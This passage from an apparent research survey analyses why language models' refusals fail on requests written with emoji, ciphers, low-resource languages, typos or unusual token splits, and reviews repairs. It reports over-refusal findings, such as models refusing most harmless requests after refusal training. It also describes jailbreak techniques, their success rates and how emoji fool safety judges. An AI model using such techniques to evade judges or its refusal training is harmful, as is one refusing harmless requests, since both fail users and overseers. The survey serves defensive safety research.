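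The evidence for this is slight. If each of the 398 samples counts for one emoji, there are about 6.5 samples per emoji, so a single scam advertisement is enough to give an emoji a rate of 15%. The researchers did not check how often the corresponding words occur in disreputable text, and the word "money" must appear in many scams too. They also chose emoji that a language model had used to depict crimes, so some association with crime was to be expected.

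The effect could also be the opposite, because a model that has often seen an emoji next to fraud might recognize a fraudulent request more easily. Cui and colleagues call the link only a potential correlation. Testing the link would require training otherwise identical models with and without the disreputable pages.

### Why another study found much less

Gopinadh and Hussain (2026), in *Emoji-Based Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, tested 50 prompts with emoji on four open models. They counted five successes (10%) each for Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, three (6%) for Llama 3 8B and none for Qwen 2 7B. In August 2026, Gopinadh reported the same prompts, models and results in *Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text*, so that paper does not add a second experiment. Maddula's study is by the same researcher but uses new requests.

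Differences between models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Llama 3 8B had a rate of 28.5% in Cui and colleagues' study and 6% in the later one. The later study also left out the commercial models, which had the highest rates in the earlier study, and this probably explains part of the gap between the headline figures.

The prompts differed more. Cui and colleagues' rewrites kept enough words to make the request clear. In the sample prompts that Gopinadh and Hussain print, emoji replace nearly every meaningful word, leaving only the basic structure of a question. Between 30% and 50% of the replies were classed as "partial", a category for ambiguous replies in which the model had often taken the prompt as harmless and given it a positive meaning. Strong refusal training is unlikely to explain Mistral 7B's low rate of 10%, because the model answered nearly all the plain requests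 in Maddula's study. It probably did not understand the emoji prompts.

Gopinadh and Hussain did not test the same requests in plain English, so their results cannot show whether emoji made harmful answers more or less likely. The results also do not show that Qwen was safer than the other models. The paper reports a significant difference between the models, with a chi-square statistic of 32.94, but the counts it lists give about 9.4, which is below the 12.6 needed for significance with six degrees of freedom.

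The grading also differed. Gopinadh and Hussain sorted replies with lists of keywords and then checked them by hand. A word such as "harm" counted towards success, though it is also common in refusals. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how much such choices can matter. It applied three scoring methods to requests in low-resource languages. A search for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attempts as successes, a fine-tuned scorer counted 62.7%, and a third method counted 2.7%. On one model, 31 of the 50 replies the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English. Graders face the same problem when a reply explains a row of emoji.

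No published study appears to have tested emoji on the leading models of 2026. The newest model Cui and colleagues tested was Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Maddula tested only models small enough to run on a personal computer. The 65.8% for GPT-4o was measured on a model from August 2024, so it is weak evidence about that model's successors.

### Refusal training without emoji

Some of the same researchers later tested whether ordinary refusal training also protects against emoji. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on safety examples in English, Chinese and Korean, then gave them harmful requests with emoji, sorted by how closely the emoji matched the meaning of the original words. Before the extra training, the attack success rate was 29% for close matches and 33% for indirect ones. Five training methods reduced the rate to between 3% and 10% for close matches and between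 4% and 21% for indirect ones.

Plain supervised training on refusals, the simplest of the five, cut the rate from 29% to 4% for close matches and from 33% to 10% for indirect ones. Refusal training on ordinary text therefore carried over to emoji, which counts against the idea that a model can refuse only in forms its safety data cover. It carried over less well when the model had to work out the meaning in several steps.

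The figures for indirect emoji may be too high. In the example that the paper labels unsafe, the model treated a request about buying illegal drugs as a risk-assessment exercise and explained the emoji one by one, but Yang and colleagues describe that reply as safe but mistaken. They give no refusal rates for harmless requests with emoji, so some of the improvement could come from over-refusal.

### Emoji and judge models

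Emoji can also mislead judge models, which grade other models' replies. In *Emoji Attack*, Wei, Liu and Erichson (2025) tested ten judges on 552 replies that GPT-3.5 Turbo had given to jailbreak prompts. On average, the judges flagged 62.4% of the replies as unsafe, and 50.4% when the prompts also led GPT-3.5 Turbo to put emoji in its replies. The researchers had selected prompts whose replies contained no refusal phrases, so some of the unflagged replies may have been harmless.

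A second test avoids that problem by adding emoji to 1,432 harmful texts without changing anything else. Four open judge models flagged 83% of the texts on average without emoji and 41% with them. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude flagged more than 90% either way. Splitting words with spaces also lowered the open models' scores, which suggests that broken tokens are part of the cause. The commercial judges seemed to respond more to what the emoji meant. In another test, an innocent-looking emoji usually made them less likely to flag a reply, and a hostile one often had the opposite effect.

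This makes emoji studies harder to interpret, because requests with emoji are more likely to get replies with emoji. A study will understate the effect if the judge misses harm in those replies, and overstate it if hostile emoji lead the judge to rate harmless replies as harmful. GPT-4o, which graded the replies in Cui and colleagues' study, was not among the ten judges. GPT-4 was one of the most reliable of them, so the error in the study's figures may be small, but having people grade a sample would be a better check.

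Classifiers had trouble with emoji before chat assistants became common. *Hatemoji* (2021) used 3,930 test cases to show that commercial and academic detectors of hate speech often failed when the hate was expressed partly in emoji. Detectors retrained on new examples that people wrote to fool a detector became substantially better at recognizing hate expressed with emoji and remained good at recognizing it in plain text.

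## The three explanations compared

The six cases support the three explanations unevenly. In this table, "untested" means no experiment on that case could have counted against the explanation.

| Case | Mismatched generalization | Shallow safety alignment | Tokenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers and encodings | Mostly supports. Models that could not read an encoding seldom gave harmful answers. But GPT-4 could read Base64 and still refused 28 of 32 requests when it could reply in English. | Supports. Refusals became much rarer once the reply also had to be in Base64. | Untested. Encoding changes characters and tokens together. |
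| Low-resource languages | Mostly supports. Refusals fall in languages that models partly understand, but no study has shown that useful harmful answers peak there. | Untested. | Untested. Languages with more tokens per word also have less training text. |
| Typos | Little support. In three recent open models, typos turned refusals into answers about as often as the reverse. | Supports. A stray space before the reply changed its opening and removed refusals in some older models. | Mixed. The stray space formed an unusual token, but ordinary typos had little net effect. |
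| Run-on text | Untested. No study compared the same requests with and without punctuation. | Supports, but the experiments changed the reply and not the punctuation. | Untested. |
| Respelled words and re-split tokens | Supports. Two models gave more harmful answers to respelled requests, and nearly all the answers stayed on topic. | Untested. | Mixed. Re-splitting a request weakened refusal, but retraining later layers restored many refusals to respelled requests without changing their tokens. |
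| Emoji | Mixed. The models that read emoji best answered most often, but refusal training on ordinary text carried over to emoji. | Untested. The choice of requests nearly guaranteed the result. | Untested. Emoji change the symbol as well as the tokens. |

Mismatched generalization accounts for the widest range of results, but researchers usually had to guess what the safety data contained. Shallow safety alignment has stronger experimental support, because Qi and colleagues directly changed the opening of the reply. But in half of the cases, nobody has tested whether the form of a request works by changing that opening. Only splitting unaltered text into different tokens isolates the effect of tokenization, and the clearest such result comes from a single request.

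Most of these results also come from small open models or from models released before 2025. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 13 ways of altering a request, and gave partial credit for replies that leaked some harmful information. Changes to the wording had a success rate of 13% on this measure, compared with 72% to 79% for requests that asked for an unusual output format or reversed the question.

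The 13% does not measure spelling alone, because it also covers euphemisms and requests split into pieces. Some of the high rates may reflect legitimate replies, since it is often right to answer questions about how to detect a crime. Even so, surface form seems to have been one of these models' smaller weaknesses. Their developers may have added unusual text to the safety data, or refusal training may carry over to such text better in more capable models.

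### A small model with known safety data

Mismatched generalization is much easier to test when researchers control the safety data. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, using an artificial language and a model of about three million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the chat models in the six cases.

Each input had two task tokens followed by 15 to 25 text tokens. Each task token stood for an operation that replaced every text token with another according to a fixed table, and the correct output was the text after both operations. The combination of task and text determined whether an input counted as harmful, just as a request in English to design a bomb is harmful, but requests to design a bicycle or describe the history of bombs are not. Refusal training taught the model to output only an empty symbol for harmful inputs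 and to carry out the task for harmless ones.

The model learned all 12 of the language's task tokens before refusal training, which then used only ten of them. Each of the two withheld tokens performed exactly the same operation as one of the ten. The model had therefore been trained to refuse harmful inputs with the same meaning, but never ones written with the withheld tokens.

The table shows how often the model gave the expected output for harmful inputs after three kinds of refusal training. "Unlearning" rewards the refusal and also penalizes the harmful output.

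| Training method | Familiar task tokens, refused | Familiar task tokens, carried out | One withheld task token, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 99.9% | 5.0% | 98.5% |
| Direct preference optimization | 99.6% | 11.8% | 96.1% |
| Supervised examples | 99.8% | 51.6% | 100% |

The two columns for familiar tokens add up to more than 150% for supervised training, so the researchers presumably tested refusing and carrying out the task separately. The last two columns report the same measure, so they are the safest to compare. A withheld token raised the rate of carrying out the task from 5.0% to 98.5% after unlearning, and from 51.6% to 100% after supervised training. After weaker training with a lower learning rate, the model still carried out at least 92% of the task when one token was unfamiliar.

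To see what had happened inside the model, Jain and colleagues compared each input's activations a with the average for harmful inputs, μ₁, and the average for harmless ones, μ₂. They calculated

τ = ‖a − μ₁‖ − ‖a − μ₂‖,

which is positive when an input lies closer to the harmless average. Refusal training had pulled the two groups apart, and the harmful inputs that got past it lay closer to the harmless group. The changes that refusal training made to the model's weights strongly affected ordinary harmful inputs but had little effect on harmless inputs or on the ones that got through. Training had in effect added a narrow mechanism that the unfamiliar inputs did not set off. When the researchers enlarged the weight changes after supervised training, the model resisted such inputs better and still performed well on harmless ones.

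The experiment is good evidence that a gap in the safety data can be enough to stop a model from refusing, even when it fully understands the request. However, the experiment does not distinguish between mismatched generalization and tokenization. Every unfamiliar form in the artificial language was also an unfamiliar token, so both explanations predict the failure.

Real refusal training also carries over much better than it did in the small model. It reduced harmful answers to emoji requests in Yang and colleagues' study and widened the harm gap on altered text in Tülu 3. One likely reason is that a misspelled word still resembles the correct one, while a withheld task token looked nothing like its counterpart. Another is that the small model's training included nothing about harm until refusal training, whereas a large model's pretraining data includes text about crime and its consequences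 throughout.

The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* offers some support for this second reason. It reports that harmfulness directions taken from late in pretraining, before any refusal training, had a modest effect when added to the finished chat model, and that directions from later stages of training had a much larger one. Pretraining may therefore supply much of a model's representation of harm, while later training connects it more firmly to refusal.

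### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined that connection at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template that follows it, just before the reply. They chose these places after noticing that models often stopped refusing when the template's closing tokens were missing.

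The researchers averaged a model's activations over harmful instructions that it refused, and separately over harmless ones that it answered. They then compared these averages with the activations for the model's mistakes, which were harmful instructions it answered and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the instruction, the mistakes were closer to the average for instructions of the same harmfulness. At the end of the template, they were closer to the average for instructions that the model had handled the same way, by refusing or answering. For example, a harmful instruction that the model answered was closer to the harmful average at the end of the instruction and to the harmless average at the end of the template.

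Zhao and colleagues obtained a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction by subtracting averages at each position. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, so it took a further test to show that the two had different roles.

For that test, the researchers asked the model after each instruction whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the instruction could and "No" if it could not, so "No", a word typical of refusals, now meant that the instruction was harmless. The table shows the typical answers.

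| Instruction | No change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (when added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (when subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer about the instruction. The answer would have stayed "No" if the direction only encouraged refusal. Adding the refusal direction produced "No" for both harmful and harmless instructions, even though that was the wrong answer for the harmful ones. This is causal evidence that models can represent a request as harmful separately from any tendency to refuse it.

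The distinction also raises a doubt about the harmfulness scores that Aziz and colleagues measured at the last token of the prompt. If that token belonged to the chat template, the scores may partly reflect the models' tendency to refuse, and a low score in Swahili could be part of the failure to refuse rather than its cause. The scores cannot reflect refusal alone, because they still separated harmful from harmless prompts in languages where the models seldom refused.

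Zhao and colleagues tested jailbreaks that used persuasion, standard templates or optimized text, but not misspellings or rare languages. They found that some of these jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal while leaving a strong harmfulness signal. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of the persuasion prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier.

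*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals for three kinds of jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Role play suppressed only the refusal signal, and rewording suppressed only the harmfulness signal. Disguising the request as computer code, the closest of the three to a change of surface form, suppressed both and made the request look much like a harmless one. Ciphers, emoji and translations may therefore get past refusal training at different points.

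The harmfulness signal returned while the models were writing their replies, though less strongly for requests disguised as code. For role play and rewording, the refusal signal returned too, but the models kept answering. This fits shallow safety alignment. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) reports that models sometimes add a safety warning after a harmful answer, which is a visible sign of the same thing. The measurements may partly reflect topic, since harmful replies also differ from harmless ones in what they are about.

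In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and diverged in layers 20 to 28. Aswal and Jaiswal's probes on the closely related Llama-3-8B could detect respelled harmful requests in the middle layers but not in the last ones. The two studies used different requests and measures, but both suggest that recognition and refusal become less closely linked late in the network.

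### A simple threshold model

These findings make it easier to see how all three explanations could be partly right. As an illustration, suppose that a model refuses a request x, written in form f, whenever

s(x, f) + b(f) > t.

Here s is the harmfulness score that the model computes from the text, b is an offset that depends only on the form, and t is the threshold for refusal. The numbers below are invented, and t is 6. The last two columns show each score after adding the offset.

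| Form of the request | Offset | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 0 | 9 + 0 = 9, refused | 2 + 0 = 2, answered |
| Same English text, unusual split | 0 | 8 + 0 = 8, refused | 2 + 0 = 2, answered |
| Well-understood language missing from the safety data | −3 | 8 − 3 = 5, answered | 2 − 3 = −1, answered |
| Language the model barely understands | −3 | 4 − 3 = 1, answered | 3 − 3 = 0, answered |
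| Letters that resemble a known attack | +4 | 8 + 4 = 12, refused | 3 + 4 = 7, refused |

Tokenization affects the input, where an unusual split makes the words harder to interpret and can lower the score, as in the second row. Missing safety data matter at the next stage, because refusal training could correct an offset of −3 only if it included examples in that language. Training on one kind of attack could also cause over-refusal, as the last row shows. This may be why Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmless requests written in lookalike letters.

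Shallow safety alignment concerns what happens after the comparison with the threshold. In the third row, the harmful request falls only one point short of the threshold. If the model always picks its most likely token, this shortfall is enough to produce a helpful opening, and a model with shallow alignment will usually go on to write the whole answer. A model with deeper alignment could still stop partway through.

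When the model picks tokens partly at random, the formula for the logit gap converts the distance from the threshold into a probability of refusal. A total of 9, three points above the threshold, gives a 95% chance of refusal. The unusual split lowers this to 88%, and the language missing from the safety data lowers it to 27%.

The illustration also suggests how to tell a missing correction from a failure to understand. A change in the offset moves the scores of harmful and harmless requests equally, so the difference between them stays the same. Poor understanding narrows that difference, from seven points in plain English to one in the fourth row. Researchers can't distinguish the two problems by the refusal rate for harmful requests, because the model answers the harmful request in both cases. They need harmless requests in the same form and a measure of the scores inside the model.

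Some evidence from low-resource languages fits the offset explanation. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two examples of each kind in a language often improved a classifier's threshold for that language. In Gemma, a classifier adjusted with examples from one low-resource language worked almost as well in the others. Its average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.912 in the same language and 0.908 in the others. Llama's score fell from 0.804 to 0.628. Gemma may therefore apply a similar offset to several languages, while Llama needs more separate corrections.

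Real models break the rule in other ways. Qwen, for example, still failed to refuse many harmful prompts whose scores the researchers had raised. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B when the opening of a harmful reply had already been written for it. A detector that read the model's harm signal caught every harmful request without flagging any harmless ones. If refusal depended only on that signal and a threshold, adding the right amount of the harm direction should have restored every refusal without making the model refuse harmless requests. The best settings restored 71% to 83% of refusals but also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless requests.

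A single score is also too simple. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did, so a model may need different corrections for drugs and fraud even within one language.

### Identical text split differently

The explanations make different predictions when the same text is split into different tokens. The tokenization explanation predicts weaker refusals. Shallow safety alignment alone gives no reason to expect refusals to weaken or strengthen, although the new split could change the outcome for a request that was already close to the refusal threshold.

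Mismatched generalization makes different predictions depending on what counts as a form of text. If forms are kinds of writing, then safety data that cover a sentence cover it however the tokenizer splits it. But the model receives only tokens, so we could also define a form by how the tokenizer splits the text. Refusal training doesn't include unusual splits, so under this definition they are one more form that the safety data lack, and the tokenization explanation becomes a special case of mismatched generalization.

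Geh and colleagues found that a harmful request got fuller answers as its split into tokens moved further from the usual one. This counts against the narrower view but does not distinguish tokenization from the broader view. A better test would compare requests in two kinds of writing that break into equally unfamiliar tokens, where the safety data include only one kind. If refusals were equally weak for both, the tokens would matter more than the safety data's coverage.

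Under mismatched generalization, refusals can also fail in a rare dialect or an unusual style when every word is a familiar token, whereas the tokenization explanation predicts no special weakness there. In Cui and colleagues' emoji study, the rewording still weakened refusals in several models after the researchers changed the emoji back into words, so unfamiliar tokens cannot be the only cause of such failures.

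### Languages that a model barely understands

All three explanations are consistent with a model rarely refusing in a language it barely understands, but they differ in what they predict it will do instead. Mismatched generalization predicts mostly useless replies, because the model lacks the ability as well as the refusal training. Tokenization predicts that refusals weaken as words break into more pieces, even between two languages that the model understands equally well. Shallow safety alignment predicts that a reply will continue as it began, but the opening does not determine whether the rest will be useful.

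*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured understanding and harm separately. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. The average rate of harmful replies fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in those languages, but not because the models refused more. Among the harmless replies, refusals made up 70.1% in English and between 23.3% and 60.8% in six other languages, where a larger share failed to carry out the request properly.

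The study then excluded copyright requests and sorted the rest by whether the models had understood them in the lower-resource language. The rate of harmful replies was 71.0% for requests they had understood, compared with 67.9% in English, and 53.7% for requests they had not understood, compared with 63.8% in English. The drop in harmful replies thus came from requests that the models failed to understand, as mismatched generalization predicts.

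The explanation also predicts more harmful answers when a model understands a request in a poorly covered language, but the rise was only about three points. The models already gave harmful replies to most English requests, so there was little room for an increase. More than half of the replies to misunderstood requests also counted as harmful, which is odd. The models may have understood more than the test detected, or the grading may have been too broad. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests in English and whose ability varies widely across languages would provide a much clearer test.

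### Several changes at once

People often combine several changes in one message, as a bilingual user may when mixing languages, spelling by sound and adding emoji. If safety data cover each of these changes only separately, mismatched generalization predicts that the combination can still weaken refusals, until the text becomes too hard for the model to understand. The tokenization explanation predicts that an extra change matters only if it makes the tokens less familiar to the model. If shallow safety alignment is the explanation, the combinations that also change the opening of the reply should have the largest effect.

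In Aswal and Jaiswal's study, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful answers to 10% of English requests, 25% of requests that mixed Hindi and English, and 50% of mixed requests with respelled words. Each change tripled the odds of a harmful answer, from 1:9 to 1:3 and then to 1:1, although the first added 15 percentage points and the second added 25. In the threshold model, each change would lower the total by the same 1.1 points. A larger second rise in percentage points therefore doesn't show that two changes reinforce each other.

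To find out whether two changes reinforce each other, researchers need to test each alone as well as both together. Aswal and Jaiswal did not test respelled English, but Wei and colleagues tested all four combinations of plain and Base64 requests and replies. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to one of 32 plain requests, three when only the request was in Base64 and two when only the reply was. If the two changes multiplied the odds independently, GPT-4 would have given five or six harmful answers when both were in Base64, but it gave 11. Claude v1.3 gave no harmful answers with one of the changes, one with the other and 12 with both.

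These numbers are too small for a precise estimate, and one more or one fewer answer would change the prediction considerably. Still, they suggest that encoding both the request and the reply had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects. This could happen if encoding the request slightly weakened the model's recognition of harm and encoding the reply removed the familiar openings for a refusal. The model might still refuse when only one of these stages is affected, but not when both are.

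Adding another change to a request can also make a model refuse more often. Putting the respelled requests inside a well-known jailbreak template cut GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful answers from 50% to at most 18%. In the threshold model, this gives the template an offset of at least +1.5. Respelling the mixed requests also lowered Gemma's rate, but probably because it made them too hard to understand.

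There is little other direct evidence on combinations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) found that one 20-billion-parameter model gave more harmful answers to combined methods than to single ones, but those methods were ways of framing a request, not changes of surface form. No study in the six cases varied spelling, language and symbols independently. With ten possible changes, there are 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of one or more, so developers cannot write examples for every one. Training on each change separately might be enough if the effects are mostly additive, but if they reinforce each other, developers would also need examples of the most important combinations.

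### Different repairs

The explanations can describe successive stages of one failure but suggest different repairs. If missing examples are the main problem, developers should add harmful and harmless requests in the forms that the safety data lack. This should help most with those forms. If unfamiliar tokens are the main problem, varying how text is split into tokens during refusal training or using a byte-level model should help, even without examples of new kinds of writing. Neither change would be likely to help with a translated harmful request whose words are already familiar tokens.

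If the opening of the reply is the main problem, developers should train models to stop partway through a harmful answer. That should reduce failures across many forms, including ones the developers did not think of, because the model can act on signs of harm it detects while writing. It may work less well for requests disguised as code, since Chua and colleagues found a weaker harmfulness signal during those replies. It would also do little for harmless requests that the model refuses because they look suspicious.

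The repairs can also fail in different ways. An offset large enough to catch every harmful request in a language could make the model refuse ordinary questions in that language. Improving the model's understanding of a language could make its harmful answers more useful unless refusal also improves. A fair comparison would apply the repairs to the same model, separately and in combination, and test harmful and harmless requests in forms that none of the repairs had used.

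## Adding unusual text to the safety data

The most direct way to close a gap in the safety data is to add the missing kinds of text. Developers can translate, misspell or encode example requests and train the model to refuse the harmful ones. The best evidence on whether this works comes from experiments with languages, because researchers have trained the same model on different sets of languages and tested it on the ones they left out.

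### Refusal training in 12 European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, June 2026) introduced a dataset with more than 4,000 examples in each of 12 languages. The researchers used 2,889 per language for training. Language models wrote the harmful requests directly in each language, covering 14 kinds of harm and ten styles, including slang, dialect and misspelling. The researchers kept only requests that two safety classifiers both labelled unsafe, and paired each one with a refusal and a harmful answer.

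The study used two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from which other developers had already removed the refusal direction, and trained them to prefer refusals with direct preference optimization. The test had 1,400 new harmful requests per language. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over six higher-resource languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six lower-resource ones (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian).

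| Training languages | Training examples | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Six higher-resource | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

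Every training mix removed most of the harmful answers, even in languages the mix left out. The 70B model trained only on English still answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Adding the other languages brought both rates below 2%. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough.

Their 8B results do not support that conclusion. The model gave fewer harmful answers overall after English-only training (2.5%) than after training on the balanced mix of all 12 languages (3.5%), although the paper's text describes the balanced mix as the best for both models. In the 70B comparison, the balanced mix had 12 times as many examples as the English one, so some of its advantage could come from the extra training rather than the extra languages.

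Another set of runs avoids that problem by training the 8B model on one language at a time, with the same number of examples for each. The table shows four of the 12 runs.

| Training language | English | Spanish | Polish | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 53.9 |
| English | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| French | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Polish | 12.0 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 19.6 |
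| Latvian | 35.0 | 26.1 | 33.0 | 8.1 |

Refusal spread much better from English to Latvian than from Latvian to English. English examples reduced harmful answers in Latvian slightly more than Latvian examples did. Refusal also spread well between some related languages, such as Czech and Polish. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a developer with a small budget should first make sure the safety data are good in the languages the model knows best.

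These models may have been unusually easy to retrain. They came from chat models that had already learned to refuse, and removing one direction probably left much of that learning in place. Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions are nearly parallel across languages, so English examples could have restored a mechanism that the other languages shared. English training might transfer less in a model that had never been trained to refuse. The test requests also came from the same process as the training requests, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would respond to harmful requests that real people write.

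English-only training also made the 8B model reply in the wrong language more often. In the lower-resource languages, the share of replies in the user's own language fell from 84% to 47%, and in Slovak it was only 23%. A refusal in the wrong language still counts as safe, but it may be of little use to the person who asked. The 70B model almost always replied in the right language.

The study did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests, which is a serious omission because every training example taught a refusal. General knowledge scores barely changed, but they came from a multiple-choice test, which would not reveal whether a model had started to refuse ordinary requests. The researchers also gave the models 50 everyday tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence, and had another model grade the replies from 1 to 5 for correctness. In the lower-resource languages,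 training on all 12 languages lowered the 70B model's average score from 4.15 to 3.31. Wrongful refusals or poor writing could each explain some of that drop.

We can't learn much about unusual spelling from the misspelled and dialect requests either, because the study doesn't report results for each style separately. A reviewer found that between 61% and 88% of sampled requests matched the intended style, depending on the language. But the reviewer read machine translations into English, in which the original spelling mistakes may not have been visible.

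### Languages that the model barely understands

An earlier experiment was much less successful. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) translated a public set of preference data into five high-resource languages and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh, a form of Mongolian), then trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on all ten together. Supervised training lowered the rate of harmful replies from 77.4% to 57.4% in the high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 70.6% in the low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning lowered the rates to 66.0% and 78.0%, respectively.

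Training on a single low-resource language did not help in that language or any other. Shen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck is pretraining, in which the model saw too little text in these languages. Their rates leave out replies that were irrelevant to the request. These made up about 75% of the base model's replies in the low-resource languages and 72% after supervised training.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Latvian counts as low-resource among European languages, but it has far more text online than Kamba, and Llama 3.1 is a much stronger model than Llama 2. The 2024 model also started with no refusal training to restore. Together, the results suggest that safety data can correct a model's responses only to text the model understands.

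The quality of the added data also matters. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study of Hindi in which 40,000 filtered preference examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another study, researchers trained multilingual models to copy refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Without filtering, this raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 percentage points, because some of the copied refusals were ambiguous. A third study found that training an aligned model on a new language could weaken its refusals even when all the examples were harmless. Developers who extend a model to a new language should therefore retest its refusals, whether or not they have added safety data.

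### Misspelled, re-split and encoded prompts

There is less evidence for other kinds of unusual text. Few experiments have trained a model to refuse requests altered in one way and then tested it on requests altered in another. The closest experiment is in the random-typo study by Vega and colleagues, which included a version of Zephyr 7B that had gone through adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers attack a model and teach it to refuse the attacks. The attacks used to train this version added about 20 tokens of optimized text to the end of each harmful request.

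Typos were not in the training data, but the trained model still answered fewer harmful requests than the original Zephyr when the researchers changed random characters in them. When the researchers instead added random strings of 5 to 50 characters to the end of the requests, the protection weakened as the strings got shorter. They did not test fewer typos, so it is not clear whether the protection would also be weaker against a single wrong letter.

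The model also refused more harmless requests as the strings got longer. The increase levelled off at around 25 characters, close to the length of the text used in training. The model had probably learned, at least in part, to refuse anything followed by gibberish. That would explain why short strings, which looked less like the attacks it was trained on, got past it more easily.

The amount of change also matters when models are trained on varied tokenization. Steger and colleagues split some of the tokens in their training questions at random, then tested the model on heavily re-split text. With one extra split for every ten tokens in training, accuracy on the re-split text was 11.7 percentage points lower than on normal text. With one for every two tokens, it was only 0.5 points lower. Training on light changes therefore gave limited protection against heavy ones. Zephyr had the reverse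 problem, because it was trained on long additions and remained vulnerable to short ones. Safety data should probably include both slight and severe changes.

The program that generates the altered text can also be unable to produce some variants. One method that Steger and colleagues tested splits a token in two, then splits the pieces again. It can never split *revolution* into *re + vol + ution*, because the first split would have to produce *revol* or *volution*, and neither is in the vocabulary. Methods that could produce every split gave better protection against splits chosen to cause mistakes. All these tests measured the accuracy of answers, so we can still only guess whether the results apply to refusal.

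There is evidence that recognition of harm can extend to ciphers without new safety data. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that an existing probe for harmful content worked on enciphered text without retraining, with an AUC of about 0.99, in versions of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned to read several ciphers. But the fine-tuning came from a known method of bypassing refusals, so the result applies to an outside detector and not to the model's own decision to refuse.

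### Why harmful examples need harmless partners

Filling a gap in the safety data can cause over-refusal, as an experiment with verb tense shows. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that many models of the time answered harmful requests reworded as questions about the past. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 such questions, each paired with a refusal, mixed with varying amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the resulting models on past-tense versions of 50 other harmful requests, with 20 tries for each, and on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

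| Share of refusals in the added training data | Harmful past-tense requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to close the gap, which strongly supports adding missing forms to the safety data. Every mix contained the same number of refusals, so over-refusal rose because there was less ordinary conversation to balance them. The harmless test requests were not in the past tense, and most of the ordinary conversation was not chosen to be either, so the trained models might have refused harmless questions about history even more often than the table suggests.

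A small calculation shows why ordinary conversation is a poor substitute for harmless examples in the same form. Suppose the safety data contain h harmful requests and b harmless ones written in a certain cipher, and let q = h / (h + b). A model that notices the cipher but ignores the content can do no better than refuse with probability q. Its average training loss on the decision to refuse is then

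L = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

If the data contains no harmless examples in the cipher, q is 1 and the loss is zero. The model can fit the data perfectly by refusing everything in that cipher, so training does not teach it to read the message. With one harmless example for every 19 harmful ones, the loss is about 0.20. With equal numbers, the loss reaches its maximum of about 0.69, and the model can reduce it only by using the message's content.

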